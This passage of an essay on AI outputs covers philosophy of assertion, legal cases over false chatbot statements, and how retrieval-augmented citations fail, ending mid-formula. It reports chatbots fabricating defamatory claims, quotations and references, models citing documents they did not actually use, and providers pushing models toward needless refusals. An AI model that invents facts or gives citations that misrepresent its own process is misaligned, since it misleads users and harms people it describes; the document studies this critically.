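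Post-trained models vary more. The models that Liang and colleagues trained to satisfy customers came close to bullshit as Frankfurt described it. But GPT-5-mini often abstained instead of guessing wrongly, and GPT-4o made fewer false claims when Costello and colleagues told it to be accurate. Outputs that change in this way aren't independent of the truth. Fisher (2024), in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, similarly concludes that whether a language model bullshits depends on how it is made, and that appropriate guardrails can prevent it.

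Hicks, Humphries and Slater could answer that an accurate assistant may be sensitive to truth without being concerned for it. This is a fair distinction, but it weakens the argument for hard bullshit. If a designer's aim of making the system seem truthful can count as the system's intention, then so can a designer's aim of making it truthful, which developers such as Anthropic have. If neither counts, only the soft version is left. In that case, readers deciding whether to trust "The capital of France is Paris" will learn more from the model's sensitivity to truth than from its lack of concern for it.

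Calling an output bullshit also doesn't settle whether it is an assertion. A student who bluffs about a book they haven't read is still making claims about it, and the teacher can still demand reasons for those claims.

### Make-believe and roleplay

Mallory (2023) argues in *Fictionalism about Chatbots* that nobody asserts the sentence about Paris, but users pretend that somebody does. Mallory starts from widely held theories that words get their meaning from a speaker's intentions, from following conventions, or from the right causal links to things. If chatbots have none of these, their output is literally meaningless. *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* defends the same conclusion by arguing that models lack the right kinds of intentions, but it accepts that people can gain true beliefs and even knowledge from the outputs.

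Mallory uses an idea from Kendall Walton to explain how this is possible. In make-believe, a real object can serve as a prop that guides what the players imagine. If an actor stabbed Caesar with a banana, the audience would imagine a dagger. People can also use such a game to learn about the real world. If you imagine Italy as a boot, you can remember that Crotone is on the arch. In the same way, the user imagines that a speaker has said "The capital of France is Paris" and learns something true about France.

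Mallory applies this to ELIZA, a simple 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist. Its creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, was alarmed when his secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it alone, even though she had watched him build it. Weizenbaum thought such reactions were delusional, but Mallory thinks she was more likely playing along, which is plausible for someone who knew how the program worked. Mallory accepts that some users are deluded, and argues only that people needn't be and usually aren't.

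Mallory's make-believe is about the speaker, so the fined lawyers who submitted invented cases need not be a counterexample. They weren't pretending that the cases existed, but they could have known that no person was talking to them and still trusted the content, as someone can trust a bad map. Williams and Bayne raise a more serious objection. They think a modern chatbot is closer to being a speaker than a calculator is, whereas Mallory sees no deep difference between the two, only that a chatbot is a better prop.

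In *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, Ruyant (2025) also concludes that talking with a chatbot means engaging in a fiction. In Ruyant's account, a model represents a class of appropriate texts that its makers have constructed, and it mostly generates fictitious members of that class. But the fiction can have real effects when a person adopts it. If a travel writer copies "The capital of France is Paris" from a chatbot into a guidebook, the writer is asserting it, and readers can complain to the writer.

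A related view locates the roleplay in the model's behaviour instead of the user's imagination. Dung and Thormann (2026) describe roleplay as behaving to some degree like an agent with certain mental states without having those states. In one of their examples, a GPT model asked about its anxieties described a racing heart and sweating palms, although it has neither. The obvious explanation is that the model was producing what an anxious human character would say.

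Some defenders of the simulated-speaker view go further and hold that every model text has a virtual author, whose personality the model reconstructs as it writes. "The capital of France is Paris" would then be spoken by a helpful assistant character. This preserves the distinction between a story and an answer, because the character can both tell stories and make factual claims. But it doesn't show that anyone is committed to the claim. When an actor playing a geography teacher says that Paris is the capital, the teacher asserts it within the play, but the audience can't hold the teacher to it afterwards.

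### Whether readers can treat it as testimony

People learn most of what they know about distant places from what other people tell them, which philosophers call testimony. *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025) argues that a model's text can't play this role because it is "said by no one, to no one, for no reason". When we read a person's words, we also want access to the thinking behind them. We want to ask follow-up questions, keep track of how reliable the person is, and trace a claim back to whoever saw the evidence.

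The essay is mainly about people who publish model text as if they had written it. It argues that they shouldn't be able to excuse errors by saying a model wrote the text. This argument holds even if models have minds, because text from another mind still wouldn't be the publisher's own testimony. Someone who has checked the claim and stands behind it is in a different position, but the essay asks why that person doesn't write it in their own words.

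Its claims about models are easier to dispute. Users can ask an assistant follow-up questions, and the complaint that no investigation lies behind the text applies less to a system that searches and runs experiments before answering than it did to a chatbot of 2025. One reader compared models to people in live-action roleplay. In one such game, the players stayed in character while solving a real logic puzzle about how the game's magic worked. So even if an assistant is only a character, real intellectual work could lie behind what it says. The reply was that models at the time couldn't do this as well as people, notably because they can't learn from a few examples the way people sometimes do.

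Another response is to drop the requirement that a speaker have a mind. In the philosopher Jennifer Lackey's account of testimony, the reliability of the statement matters more than the speaker's state of mind. A sufficiently reliable assistant could then give something very close to testimony about the capital of France. But reliability is separate from accountability. An assistant might be right about capitals 99.9% of the time with nobody answerable for its errors, while a friend who is often wrong can still owe you an apology. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* presents a dilemma: either chatbots don't really speak, or we need to broaden our notion of responsibility to include them.

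### What models know about asserting

It sounds absurd for Robin to say "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", although it could well be true and someone else could sensibly say the same about her. This is Moore's paradox, named after the philosopher G. E. Moore. The usual explanation is that by asserting "It is raining", Robin presents herself as believing it, and she then denies believing it. The absurdity therefore comes from the act of asserting. If Robin only reads the words "It is raining" aloud, she doesn't present herself as believing them, and can add without absurdity that she doesn't.

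In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) used the paradox to test whether models understand what assertion requires of a speaker. They gave 11 open-weight models and Claude Haiku 5.5 three versions of each of 200 statements: a coherent one ("The side gate is closed, but that's okay"), a contradiction ("The side gate is closed, but it isn't"), and a Moorean one ("The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that"). The models had to judge whether what the speaker said made sense. Overall, they accepted the coherent sentences most often, the Moorean ones less often, and the contradictions least often, which is also how people rank them.

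The models might have memorised that sentences of this form are bad. But rewording the second half, or inserting other words between the halves, didn't make them accept the Moorean sentences more often. Zheng and colleagues then put the same words in a different situation, where Robin's teacher asks her to read out the sentence on her worksheet, "The side gate is closed", and add her own comment. She reads it and adds "but I don't believe that".

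The researchers used two controls to check whether the classroom setting made the models more lenient in general. One was the coherent sentence. The other was Robin saying "It's my turn, but I don't believe that", where she still asserts the first half because it isn't on the worksheet. The table shows how much the classroom setting changed acceptance, in percentage points.

| What Robin says | Models reasoned first | No reasoning |
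|---|---|---|
| Moorean sentence, first half read aloud | +53 | +40 |
| Coherent sentence | +6 | +15 |
| Moorean sentence, first half not read aloud | −4 | +10 |

The setting itself may therefore account for 10 to 15 points of the 40-point rise without reasoning, but it seems to account for almost none of the 53-point rise with reasoning. Acceptance of the coherent sentence was already high, so it had less room to rise. Most of the models distinguish between asserting a sentence and reading it out.

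They might do this by thinking about what Robin believes, or by applying a rule that they learned from texts about the paradox. To find out, Zheng and colleagues asked each model two kinds of question. One was which sentences Robin could say in a given state of mind, and the other was which states of mind she could be in, given what she had said. The Rational Speech Act framework, a mathematical model of conversation, connects the two:

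L(state | sentence) ∝ P(state) × S(sentence | state)

S is the probability that a speaker in that state would say the sentence, P is how likely the state was beforehand, and L is how likely a listener should find the state after hearing the sentence. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". If S is zero, L must be zero, so if Robin would never say something in a certain state, a listener who hears her say it should rule that state out.

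The models applied inconsistently the rule that people should assert what they believe. Suppose Robin has evidence that the gate is closed but believes that it is open. When asked what she could say, the models followed the rule and had her assert only that the gate isn't closed. But when asked to interpret "The gate is closed, but I don't believe that", they accepted that Robin could say it in this state. Having the models reason before answering made such mismatches more frequent.

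The models' answer as listeners is defensible on its own. Someone on a glass walkway might know about the safety inspections, still expect the glass to give way, and say "The skywalk is safe, but I do not believe it is". But the answer conflicts with the models' own view of what such a speaker would say. Their written reasoning suggests why. The Qwen models and Claude Haiku named Moore in more than 89% of their reasoning, and models tended to recall the paradox and apply or reinterpret its rule. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the paradox as a fact about sentences rather than a requirement on speakers.

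This bears on the objection that models can't assert because they don't understand what asserting involves. The models clearly have some knowledge of it, beyond what a memorised list of bad sentences would give them, but they don't seem to apply it consistently to a speaker's state of mind. That pattern fits Williams and Bayne's idea of partial understanding better than the claim that models have no understanding at all.

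The models were judging Robin's words, so the experiment can't show that they make assertions themselves. A spectator can know that a chess move is illegal without playing, and a toddler can assert something by saying "zoo!" without being able to explain Moore's paradox. The experiment also didn't test whether a model would lose anything by being wrong, the condition that Butlin and Viebahn think current models fail.

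An assistant could, however, produce something close to a Moorean sentence about itself, such as "The capital of France is Paris, but I'm a language model and don't have beliefs." A geography teacher who said "The capital of France is Paris, but I don't believe that" would sound absurd. The assistant's sentence sounds merely pedantic, perhaps because users take the first half as information and don't expect anyone to be vouching for it.

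## Who answers for a false output

People often speak and act through somebody else. Garcia-Godinez's *Proxy Responsibility* (2026) mentions a landlord who sells a property through an estate agent and a jury that announces its verdict through a foreperson. If a model can't answer for its sentences, perhaps a person or company asserts them through the model in a similar way. Philosophers call this proxy assertion.

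Philip Nickel proposed this view for machines in 2013, and Williams and Bayne retell his example. A father sends his eight-year-old daughter to the shop for a bag of flour. The daughter does the talking, but the father makes the request and is responsible for it. On this view, an assistant's statement "The capital of France is Paris" can be a real assertion even if the assistant has no beliefs and nothing to lose, as long as somebody behind it has beliefs and something to lose.

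It can be hard to identify who answers for a false output. Green and Michel describe a police department that uses an AI system to issue traffic fines and endorses all the fines in advance. But when a user asks an assistant for a minor botanist's birthday, the user isn't asserting the answer, and nobody at the developer has seen it.

Williams and Bayne add that there are two kinds of proxy, and that neither fits a chatbot well. One kind merely passes on words, like someone reading out a script, but if that is enough for proxy assertion, talking clocks make proxy assertions too. The other kind has some discretion, like a spokesperson, who makes their own assertions about what the employer thinks. Doing so requires all the abilities that models may lack. This is a good objection to proxy assertion as an account of what chatbots do. It matters less to someone who has received a false answer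 and wants to know where to complain, because a person or organization may still be responsible for words that a proxy merely passes on.

Guido Löhr argues in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* that often nobody is a suitable person to hold responsible for a chatbot's false statement. He imagines a future version of Amazon's Alexa that adapts to its owner. If you order chocolate through it and receive socks, Amazon owes you an apology. But if it tells you that the sun is shining and it isn't, Löhr thinks it would be inappropriate to blame Amazon, because Amazon sold you a device that learns from its mistakes and can't control each sentence the device produces. A friend who told you the same thing would owe you in particular an apology or an excuse. Löhr's solution is to broaden our notion of responsibility.

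He gives a lot of weight to control over single sentences. A developer can't predict which birthday a model will get wrong, but it can measure how often the model gets birthdays wrong, train it to abstain, and decide whether to release it. HIIG's *The AI agent that bit back*, about an AI agent that published a defamatory text, similarly suggests that accountability may fit better at the level of system design when no human decided what the agent would say.

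### A book about truth with invented quotations

Responsibility for a model's text is clearest when someone publishes it under their own name. In May 2026 Steven Rosenbaum published *The Future of Truth*, a book about how AI affects our idea of truth. Futurism reported that the New York Times had found more than half a dozen false or misattributed quotations in it. In one, the technology journalist Kara Swisher compares a language model to a mirror that is "ultimately empty behind the surface". FlowingData's *Book about future of truth contains generated quotes* (2026) includes her reply that she "never said that". Another quotation came from a real interview with the writer Meredith Broussard, but Rosenbaum credited it to one of her books.

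Rosenbaum had used ChatGPT and Claude for research, writing and editing, and disclosed this in the acknowledgements. He told the Times that this "does not excuse these errors, of which I take full responsibility", and promised corrections. In later interviews he put more of the blame on the chatbots. But even with the disclosure, he had presented the quotations to readers as real.

Rosenbaum asserted that Swisher had said the words he printed as her quotation. Readers would also take Swisher to have asserted the comparison with a mirror, but Rosenbaum couldn't assert it for her. Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, warn that AI can lead people to hold individuals responsible for claims they never made. They also argue that a machine's "assertions" can justify a belief only where one or more people accept responsibility for them. Rosenbaum's case suggests that accepting responsibility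 isn't enough. He accepted it in full, but that didn't make the quotations better evidence of what Swisher thinks. For that, someone needed to compare them with her actual words.

Courts apply much the same rule to people who file AI-written documents. According to the UK law firm Browne Jacobson, courts can sanction litigants who submit AI-generated falsehoods. They can also sanction the litigants' lawyers and refer them to their professional regulator.

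### A customer who relied on the answer

A company can be held responsible for a false chatbot answer that none of its staff has read. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. According to its reply, he could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. But Air Canada's policy didn't allow claims after travel, and the airline refused to pay.

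In February 2024 British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation and awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages. The airline had argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal held that the chatbot was part of the website and that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make it accurate. Air Canada also pointed out that another page had the correct policy. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should know which part of the site to trust.

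The Air Canada case is close to Nickel's example of the father and daughter, since the airline had set up the chatbot to tell customers about its fares. The conversation took place in the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the chatbot may have worked quite differently from today's assistants, but the tribunal's reasons didn't depend on how the chatbot produced its text.

### People whom an output defames

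In most of the other well-known cases, the person who complains is the one the false statement is about. In 2023 the journalist Fred Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights organisation. ChatGPT falsely stated that the lawsuit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling the foundation's money. Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia and lost in May 2025.

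The court had three reasons. First, as Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) explains, a statement is defamatory only if a reader could reasonably understand it as describing actual facts, and a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have understood the output that way. Second, Walters hadn't shown that OpenAI was at fault. He argued that OpenAI was negligent because it knew ChatGPT could make mistakes. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes the judge's answer that under such a rule nobody could operate a language model, however careful they were. Third, Walters had no damages to recover. Riehl soon found out that the claim was false and never published it.

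A year later, the Regional Court of Munich ruled against Google. Its AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear with search results, had tied two publishers to scams and subscription traps. *Google is liable for its AI Overviews, German court rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the linked pages contained no such connections. The system had confused the publishers with disreputable firms. According to the headnotes of LG München I (2026), the overviews are Google's own content, so Google can't use the legal protection that search engines and hosts have for other people's material. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* explains that the overviews use their own words, that they contain claims found in no source, and that treating them as search results would leave the victims without any remedy.

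The court issued a temporary injunction that forbids Google from repeating the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. In June 2026, Google told Xpert.Digital (2026) that it intended to appeal.

The two courts disagree less than their results suggest, because the plaintiffs sought different remedies. Walters wanted damages, which required him to show fault, while the publishers wanted Google to stop, which a German court can order without finding fault. A company may therefore have to withdraw a false output even when it doesn't owe damages for it.

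Other American suits are still at an early stage. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Google in October 2025 over outputs from its Bard chatbot, which he says falsely accused him of sexual assault and linked him to a white supremacist. Google objected that he hadn't identified anyone who believed the claims and hadn't shown "actual malice", which a public figure must prove. Actual malice means that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. On 24 July 2026 a Delaware judge let the suit proceed. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that the judge relied on ordinary defamation precedents and left the new questions for later. Starbuck dropped a similar suit against Meta after a settlement.

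One of those new questions is whether Google deliberately built a bias against Starbuck into its chatbot. He says the chatbot told him so. The judge wouldn't rule out, before seeing any evidence, that the chatbot can examine its own programming. But its account of its own design is weak evidence by itself, because it comes from the same system that Starbuck accuses of inventing things.

In Minnesota, LTL LED is suing Google for over $100 million. It says a Google AI tool made up a damaging statement that the cited sources didn't support, and that customers cancelled contracts as a result. According to Quinn Emanuel, a federal court sent the case back to state court in January 2026. If LTL LED can prove those cancellations, it will have the evidence of harm that Walters lacked. The legal scholars Volokh and Bambauer think that Section 230, the US law that protects websites from liability for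 what their users post, doesn't cover text that a company's own AI generates.

### Wrong data about a person

Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and take every reasonable step to correct or erase errors. A wrong birthday can be enough for a complaint, even if it doesn't damage the person's reputation.

In April 2024 the Austrian privacy group noyb complained that ChatGPT kept giving the wrong birthday for a public figure. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it couldn't correct the date and could block it only by also blocking other information about the person. A model that spreads its probability over many dates may have no single date to correct, unlike a database, where someone can overwrite the entry.

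A second complaint, filed in Norway in March 2025, concerned Arve Hjalmar Holmen. ChatGPT had falsely said that he had been convicted of murdering two of his sons, and had mixed this claim with correct details about his home town and children. Both complaints present noyb's side, and neither is a ruling.

### Whether a warning takes the claim back

Most assistants carry a notice about errors. *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2024) collects several. In August 2023, ChatGPT's notice warned of inaccurate information "about people, places or facts". By May 2024, according to the preprint, OpenAI had shortened it to "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Consider checking important information." Google warned that even Gemini's feature for double-checking answers could make mistakes.

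Such warnings helped OpenAI against Walters. AEI, an American think tank, points to OpenAI's terms of service, which tell users not to rely on outputs as a "sole source of truth". But Riehl had much more than a general warning. ChatGPT had told him that it couldn't open the link to the lawsuit and had no information from when the foundation filed it, and he had the means to check. The ruling therefore gives little guidance on cases where the reader has only the warning at the bottom of the screen.

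Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* (2025) quotes Walters's response to the disclaimers. He called OpenAI "the high-tech equivalent of the neighborhood gossip", who says that a story may not be true and then tells it anyway. The comparison is a fair criticism of a blanket notice. If an assistant gets 99% of capitals right but only 10% of obscure birthdays, "may make mistakes" is true of both and doesn't help the user decide which answers to doubt. Saying "I'm not sure of this date" would warn the user about the birthday without casting doubt on the capital.

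Companies also invite the reliance they warn against. Microsoft advertised its Bing assistant with the words "Get an actual answer", while telling users to check the facts before acting on its responses. And a notice to users can't bind the people an output describes, such as the Munich publishers, who hadn't agreed to trust AI Overviews at their own risk.

European regulators have taken a stricter view than the Georgia court. In May 2024 a task force of data protection authorities concluded that users are likely to take ChatGPT's output about people as accurate, whether or not it is. It welcomed warnings, but found that they don't satisfy the GDPR's accuracy requirement.

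Warnings may not change what readers do. A research review by O'Laughlin, Blanchard and Garvey, summarised by Analysis Group (2026), distinguishes three things that studies often confuse: scepticism (recognising that an answer is wrong or may need checking), verification (checking it) and reliance (using it in a decision). A warning mainly addresses scepticism. Rosenbaum was writing about the unreliability of AI and says he marked AI-derived material for a fact-checker, yet the false quotations still reached print.

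Fluent, confident outputs make the notice less effective. Wachter and colleagues cite experiments in which listeners found fast, confident speech more persuasive, and others in which raters found assertive model outputs more believable, though they call for more research. In the study by Asad and colleagues, students likewise mostly preferred the more committed of two deceptive answers.

### A legal duty to tell the truth

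Moffatt lost money and Starbuck can point to statements about himself, but many false outputs have no such clear victim. If an assistant gives a million people a slightly oversimplified account of a medical study, no single reader has much of a legal case. Wachter and colleagues call this "careless speech", which they define as plausible, confident and helpful-looking output that contains factual inaccuracies, misleading references or biased information. They consider it more dangerous than obvious hallucinations because experts miss it too, and because the damage to science, education and shared knowledge builds up slowly.

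They found only scattered duties to tell the truth in EU law, mostly for particular professions, sectors or state bodies. The best precedent they found was a German Federal Court of Justice ruling that held Google liable for defamatory autocomplete suggestions. The Munich court's later ruling is a step in the direction they hoped for, but it covers only statements that injure an identifiable company. They propose a new duty for providers of general-purpose models to minimise careless speech by aligning models with reliable sources and making those sources more plural and representative.

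A duty to minimise falsehoods avoids the Georgia judge's concern, since a careful developer could meet it and still make mistakes. It is also more practical now than in 2024, when Wachter and colleagues wrote that models have no internal conception of confidence. Researchers have since found signals inside models that indicate missing knowledge, and GPT-5-mini often declines to answer. A regulator could reasonably ask why a developer hadn't used such methods.

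It is harder to say who would decide what is true. Wachter and colleagues accept that a complete fix would require an exhaustive and widely accepted body of knowledge, which doesn't exist, and they want open, democratic processes to guide alignment. People could use such a process to choose which sources a developer should use, but not to determine whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. Representative sources might repeat the myth. Lawmakers could limit the duty to settled facts, such as capitals and court records. But Wachter and colleagues criticise current training for favouring easily verified facts over questions with several defensible answers, so a limited duty would leave out much of what worries them.

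The duty could also limit what people can discuss. *Speech without a speaker* (2025) examines whether AI output counts as constitutionally protected speech, and whether that would limit lawmakers' power over its content. Even if a model has no right to speak, its users have an interest in reading unpopular arguments. A provider that is penalized for falsehoods but not for refusals has a reason to make its model refuse. If the penalty is heavy, the model should answer only when its answer is almost certain to be true, and few claims about a new drug or a recent war would meet that standard.

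Leaving the law as it is doesn't remove this problem, because developers already choose what their models will discuss. The Future of Free Speech (2025) examines how both private and public governance of AI affect free expression. Providers would have less reason to refuse to answer if a legal duty accepted as truthful an answer that clearly labels a claim as disputed and gives the minority view. Courts would then have to judge whether the label was fair, which is easier than deciding the dispute.

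## How outputs are tied to documents, and where that fails

Labelling a claim as disputed helps readers most when they can look at the evidence themselves. Many assistants now provide some of that evidence by searching the web or a company's files before they answer and adding citations to their answers. Unlike a general warning, a citation lets the reader check a particular claim. But citations can be wrong, and a reader who sees one may be less inclined to check.

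### From a question to a checked answer

The usual way to tie outputs to documents is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A search program finds passages related to the question and adds them to the model's input before the model writes its answer. Parcalabescu's *Bounding Hallucinations* illustrates RAG with a supplier contract. A buyer found a defect in a delivery 15 working days ago and has now notified the supplier in a signed letter. The contract allows 10 working days for notice, so the letter is too late. It does satisfy another clause, which requires notice in writing.

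The system first has to turn the buyer's question into a search query. If the buyer named the supplier three messages earlier and now asks only "Is the notice still in time?", a query made from that sentence alone will omit the supplier. *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025), a research survey, therefore stresses using the earlier conversation to work out what the user wants to know.

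Retrieval comes next. The system has already converted every passage into a list of numbers that roughly represents its meaning. It converts the query in the same way and fetches the passages with the most similar numbers, as *Great Disappearance Acts Generative Search and Shadow Banning* (2026) describes. But a similar passage needn't contain the answer. The clause about written notice and the deadline in another supplier's contract are both as closely related to the question as the clause about the deadline.

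The third step is to select which passages to give the model. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, fetched 30 passages per question, reranked them with a second program, and gave the model the top five. If the passage that settled the question ranked sixth, the model never received it. The passages were only 100 tokens long, and cutting documents into such short pieces can separate a rule from its exception, or a figure from the note that explains it.

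The model then generates the answer. Developers usually instruct it to prioritize the passages, but it can still misread them, combine them wrongly or answer from what it learned in training. If the search missed the ten-day clause, the model may answer that the notice is in time because the letter meets the written-form rule.

*Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph* (2026) writes retrieval and generation as a product:

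P(answer | question) = P(passages | question) × P(answer | question, passages)

This is the probability of reaching the answer through one particular set of passages. If the search finds the ten-day clause 90% of the time, and the model answers correctly 90% of the time when it has the clause, the chance of getting the right answer this way is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. As with the pretraining loss, the formula does not depend on whether the passages are true.

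A checker has to split the answer into separate claims. The sentence "It had to be in writing and arrive within ten working days, so it's late" contains three, and the citation for one may not support the others. The checker also has to replace "it" with "the buyer's notice" so that each claim can be understood on its own.

The last step is to compare each claim with its source. People do this slowly, so developers often use another model or a similarity score instead. *The Semantic Illusion* (2025) warns that such scores don't carry over well between datasets. The same cut-off score might catch 90% of hallucinations in one dataset and 60% in another.

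### What counts as support

The standard test comes from *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021). A source P supports a sentence s if an ordinary listener would agree with the statement "According to P, s".

In one example, a user asks a system about George Harrison's first solo album and then how old he was when it came out. The system answers, "He was 25 years old." This sentence can't be tested as written because it doesn't identify the person or the time, so the checker first expands it to "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album 'Wonderwall Music' was released". The source is a Wikipedia paragraph that gives Harrison's date of birth as 25 February 1943 and the album's release as November 1968. The paragraph doesn't mention his age, but it supports the claim because the two dates imply that he was 25.

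How much reasoning the listener may add is a matter of judgement. Suppose a source gives the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and the system states that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy lasts 558 minutes. The sum is right, but the listener also has to know that these three films make up the trilogy. Rashkin and colleagues list this as a hard case because people differ in how much background knowledge they have.

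The test deliberately does not check whether the source is true. Rashkin and colleagues treat source quality as a separate question that needs its own measure.

### Citation recall and precision

Citation recall and citation precision measure how well an answer's citations support its claims. Recall is the share of claims that are fully supported by their citations, and precision is the share of citations that support the claim they accompany. For example, if 8 of an answer's 10 claims are fully supported, recall is 8/10 = 0.8. If 9 of its 12 citations support their claims, precision is 9/12 = 0.75.

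Either figure is easy to raise at the expense of the other. A system that cited every page on the internet after every claim would have high recall but precision close to zero. A system that made ten claims and cited a good source for only one of them would have a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.1.

The definitions come from *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023), which also covers citations that support only part of a claim. If a response says that cycling improves heart health and lowers cholesterol, and cites one source for each half, both citations count towards precision because together they support the whole claim. They wouldn't count if another citation supported the whole claim by itself.

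Liu and colleagues ran 1,450 queries on each of four generative search engines: Bing Chat, NeevaAI, perplexity.ai and YouChat. On average, citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences in the answers, and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to. These figures date from early 2023 and don't describe today's products. Answers that people rated as more helpful often had less accurate citations, a finding that may last longer than the figures. Liu and colleagues suggest that systems that copied closely from web pages cited them accurately but included material that didn't help the user.

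They also counted every statement about the outside world as needing a citation, even "The Pope is Catholic". This strictness is useful because errors can occur in statements that seem too obvious to cite. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) examined failed proofs by a language model and found that most of the citations were to real papers, for real reasons. The mistakes were in uncited assertions that sounded like background knowledge. Giving the model the right papers wouldn't have helped, because it could still make such assertions without citing anything.

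### Four ways a citation can fail

Citation recall and precision measure whether the cited sources support the output, but a citation can also fail because the source does not exist, the model did not use it, or the source itself is false.

References to nonexistent sources are typical of models that cite from memory. The fined lawyers had cited court cases that didn't exist, and the problem persists. BMJ Future Health (2026) reports a study that put 250 medical questions to five chatbots. The references were on average only 40% complete, and because of hallucinations and fabricated citations, no chatbot produced a fully accurate reference list. Even so, the chatbots gave few caveats, and only Meta AI refused any questions, two in total. In a RAG system, this is the easiest failure to prevent, because a program can reject any citation that isn't among the retrieved documents.

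A real source may also fail to support the claim. One of the search engines that Liu and colleagues tested answered that the James Webb Space Telescope had captured the first direct image of an exoplanet, and cited a NASA page about Webb confirming its first exoplanet. A reader could have noticed the difference by opening the link, but probably not by seeing only that it led to NASA.

It is much harder to tell whether the model used the source. Wallat and colleagues give the example of a model that answers "Berlin" when asked for the capital of Germany. It has two documents, one stating that Berlin is the capital and one praising Berlin's nightlife. A model that answered from memory might then look for a document containing the word "Berlin" and cite either one, which they call post-rationalisation. Citing the nightlife document is plainly bad, but if the model cites the other one, its output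 is identical to that of a model that relied on the document. Wallat and colleagues therefore call a citation faithful only if the source supports the claim and also had a causal effect on it.

A cited document can support a claim even if the model answered from memory. This hardly matters to a reader who opens the document and sees that Berlin is the capital. But lawyers and doctors often work with long, difficult documents and can't easily check every citation, so they take a citation as a sign that the model read the source. If the model relied on its memory instead, the citation will mislead them on the first question where the document differs from what is usual.

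Finally, the source can exist, support the claim and influence the answer, and still be false. Euronews (2025) describes a fabricated report that imitated a Romanian news outlet and claimed that Igor Grosu, the leader of Moldova's parliament, had likened Moldovans to a "flock of sheep". Six chatbots, including Claude, Copilot and Perplexity, repeated the claim as fact, and several linked to sites in the Pravda network as their source. An answer that attributes the claim to one of these sites may accurately report what the site published, even though the claim itself is false.

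### Testing whether the model used the source

The obvious way to test whether an answer depends on its source is to change the source and see whether the answer changes. If a tester edits the document to read "The capital of Germany is Bonn" and the model still answers "Berlin" and cites the document, the model isn't following it. Removing the passage is less informative, because a model that learned the capital in training will still answer "Berlin", even if it relied on the passage when it was there. The cleanest tests therefore use facts that exist only in the documents, such as the terms of one supplier's contract.

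Wallat and colleagues used a different test, based on the idea that adding an irrelevant document shouldn't change what a model cites. They asked Command R+, a model Cohere had trained to cite sources, to answer real search queries using Wikipedia passages. They then picked a short phrase for which the model had cited a source, such as "Emperor penguin", and added it to the end of another document, where it made no sense. If the model now cited that document for the phrase, it was probably just matching words.

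The model cited the document containing the planted phrase in 12% of cases when the document was random, 57% when the model had rated it as relevant but hadn't previously cited it, and 55% when the model had already cited it for something else. The 57% is the share of planted phrases that led to a citation, not the share of the model's ordinary citations that it made up afterwards, so Wallat and colleagues overstate the result when they summarise it as up to 57% of citations lacking faithfulness. The experiment covers only one model, from 2024, but it shows that a citation from such a system isn't reliable evidence of what the model read.

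If a system writes its answer first and then searches for documents to cite, the citations can't be faithful, because the documents can't have influenced the answer. By contrast, *GraphRAGProv* (El Amrani and Galárraga, 2026) converts the documents into a database of simple statements, each linked to the sentence it came from. A database query then computes the answer and records which statements it combined. This record is exact, but the statements may not match the text, and the query may not match the question. A demonstration of 400 cases revealed both kinds of error, even where the final answer was correct.

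### Training a model to depend on the document

*Bounding Hallucinations* (Deiseroth, Höth and colleagues, 2025), the paper that Parcalabescu's article explains, turns the removal of passages into a training method. The method's names come from a branch of complexity theory in which a prover, Merlin, tries to convince a verifier, Arthur, that a claim is true. A good verifier accepts proofs of true claims and can't be tricked into accepting false ones.

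Here, Arthur is the language model in training. Merlin and Morgana are two procedures that hide parts of the retrieved text. Merlin keeps the sentences that help Arthur answer correctly and hides others. Morgana hides the helpful sentences and leaves the rest, so the text still looks relevant. In the contract example, Merlin would keep the ten-day clause, and Morgana would leave only the clause about written notice. Arthur should answer in the first case and abstain in the second, without being told which procedure prepared the text.

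To find the sentences that matter, the software hides one sentence at a time and measures how much Arthur's probability for the correct answer falls. Testing every combination would be impractical because 40 sentences can be combined in more than a trillion ways. The software repeats the measurement during training so that Morgana removes what the current version of Arthur relies on.

Arthur then minimises a weighted sum of three losses:

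loss = a × loss(original text) + b × loss(Merlin's text) + c × loss(Morgana's text)

The first two are small when Arthur gives the correct answer a high probability. In the 2025 paper, the third rewards both the correct answer and an abstention. Parcalabescu describes a stricter standard, under which only abstaining on Morgana's text counts as success, because a correct answer without the evidence must have come from memory or luck. Raising the weight c makes the model more cautious.

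Two error rates measure the result. The completeness error, c′, is how often Arthur fails to answer correctly when it has Merlin's text. The soundness error, s, is how often Morgana's text leads it to a wrong answer, or under the stricter standard, to any answer. Deiseroth and colleagues combine them into one effective error rate,

e = c′ + s / (1 − c′ + s)

and calculate a minimum for how much information the answer takes from the text:

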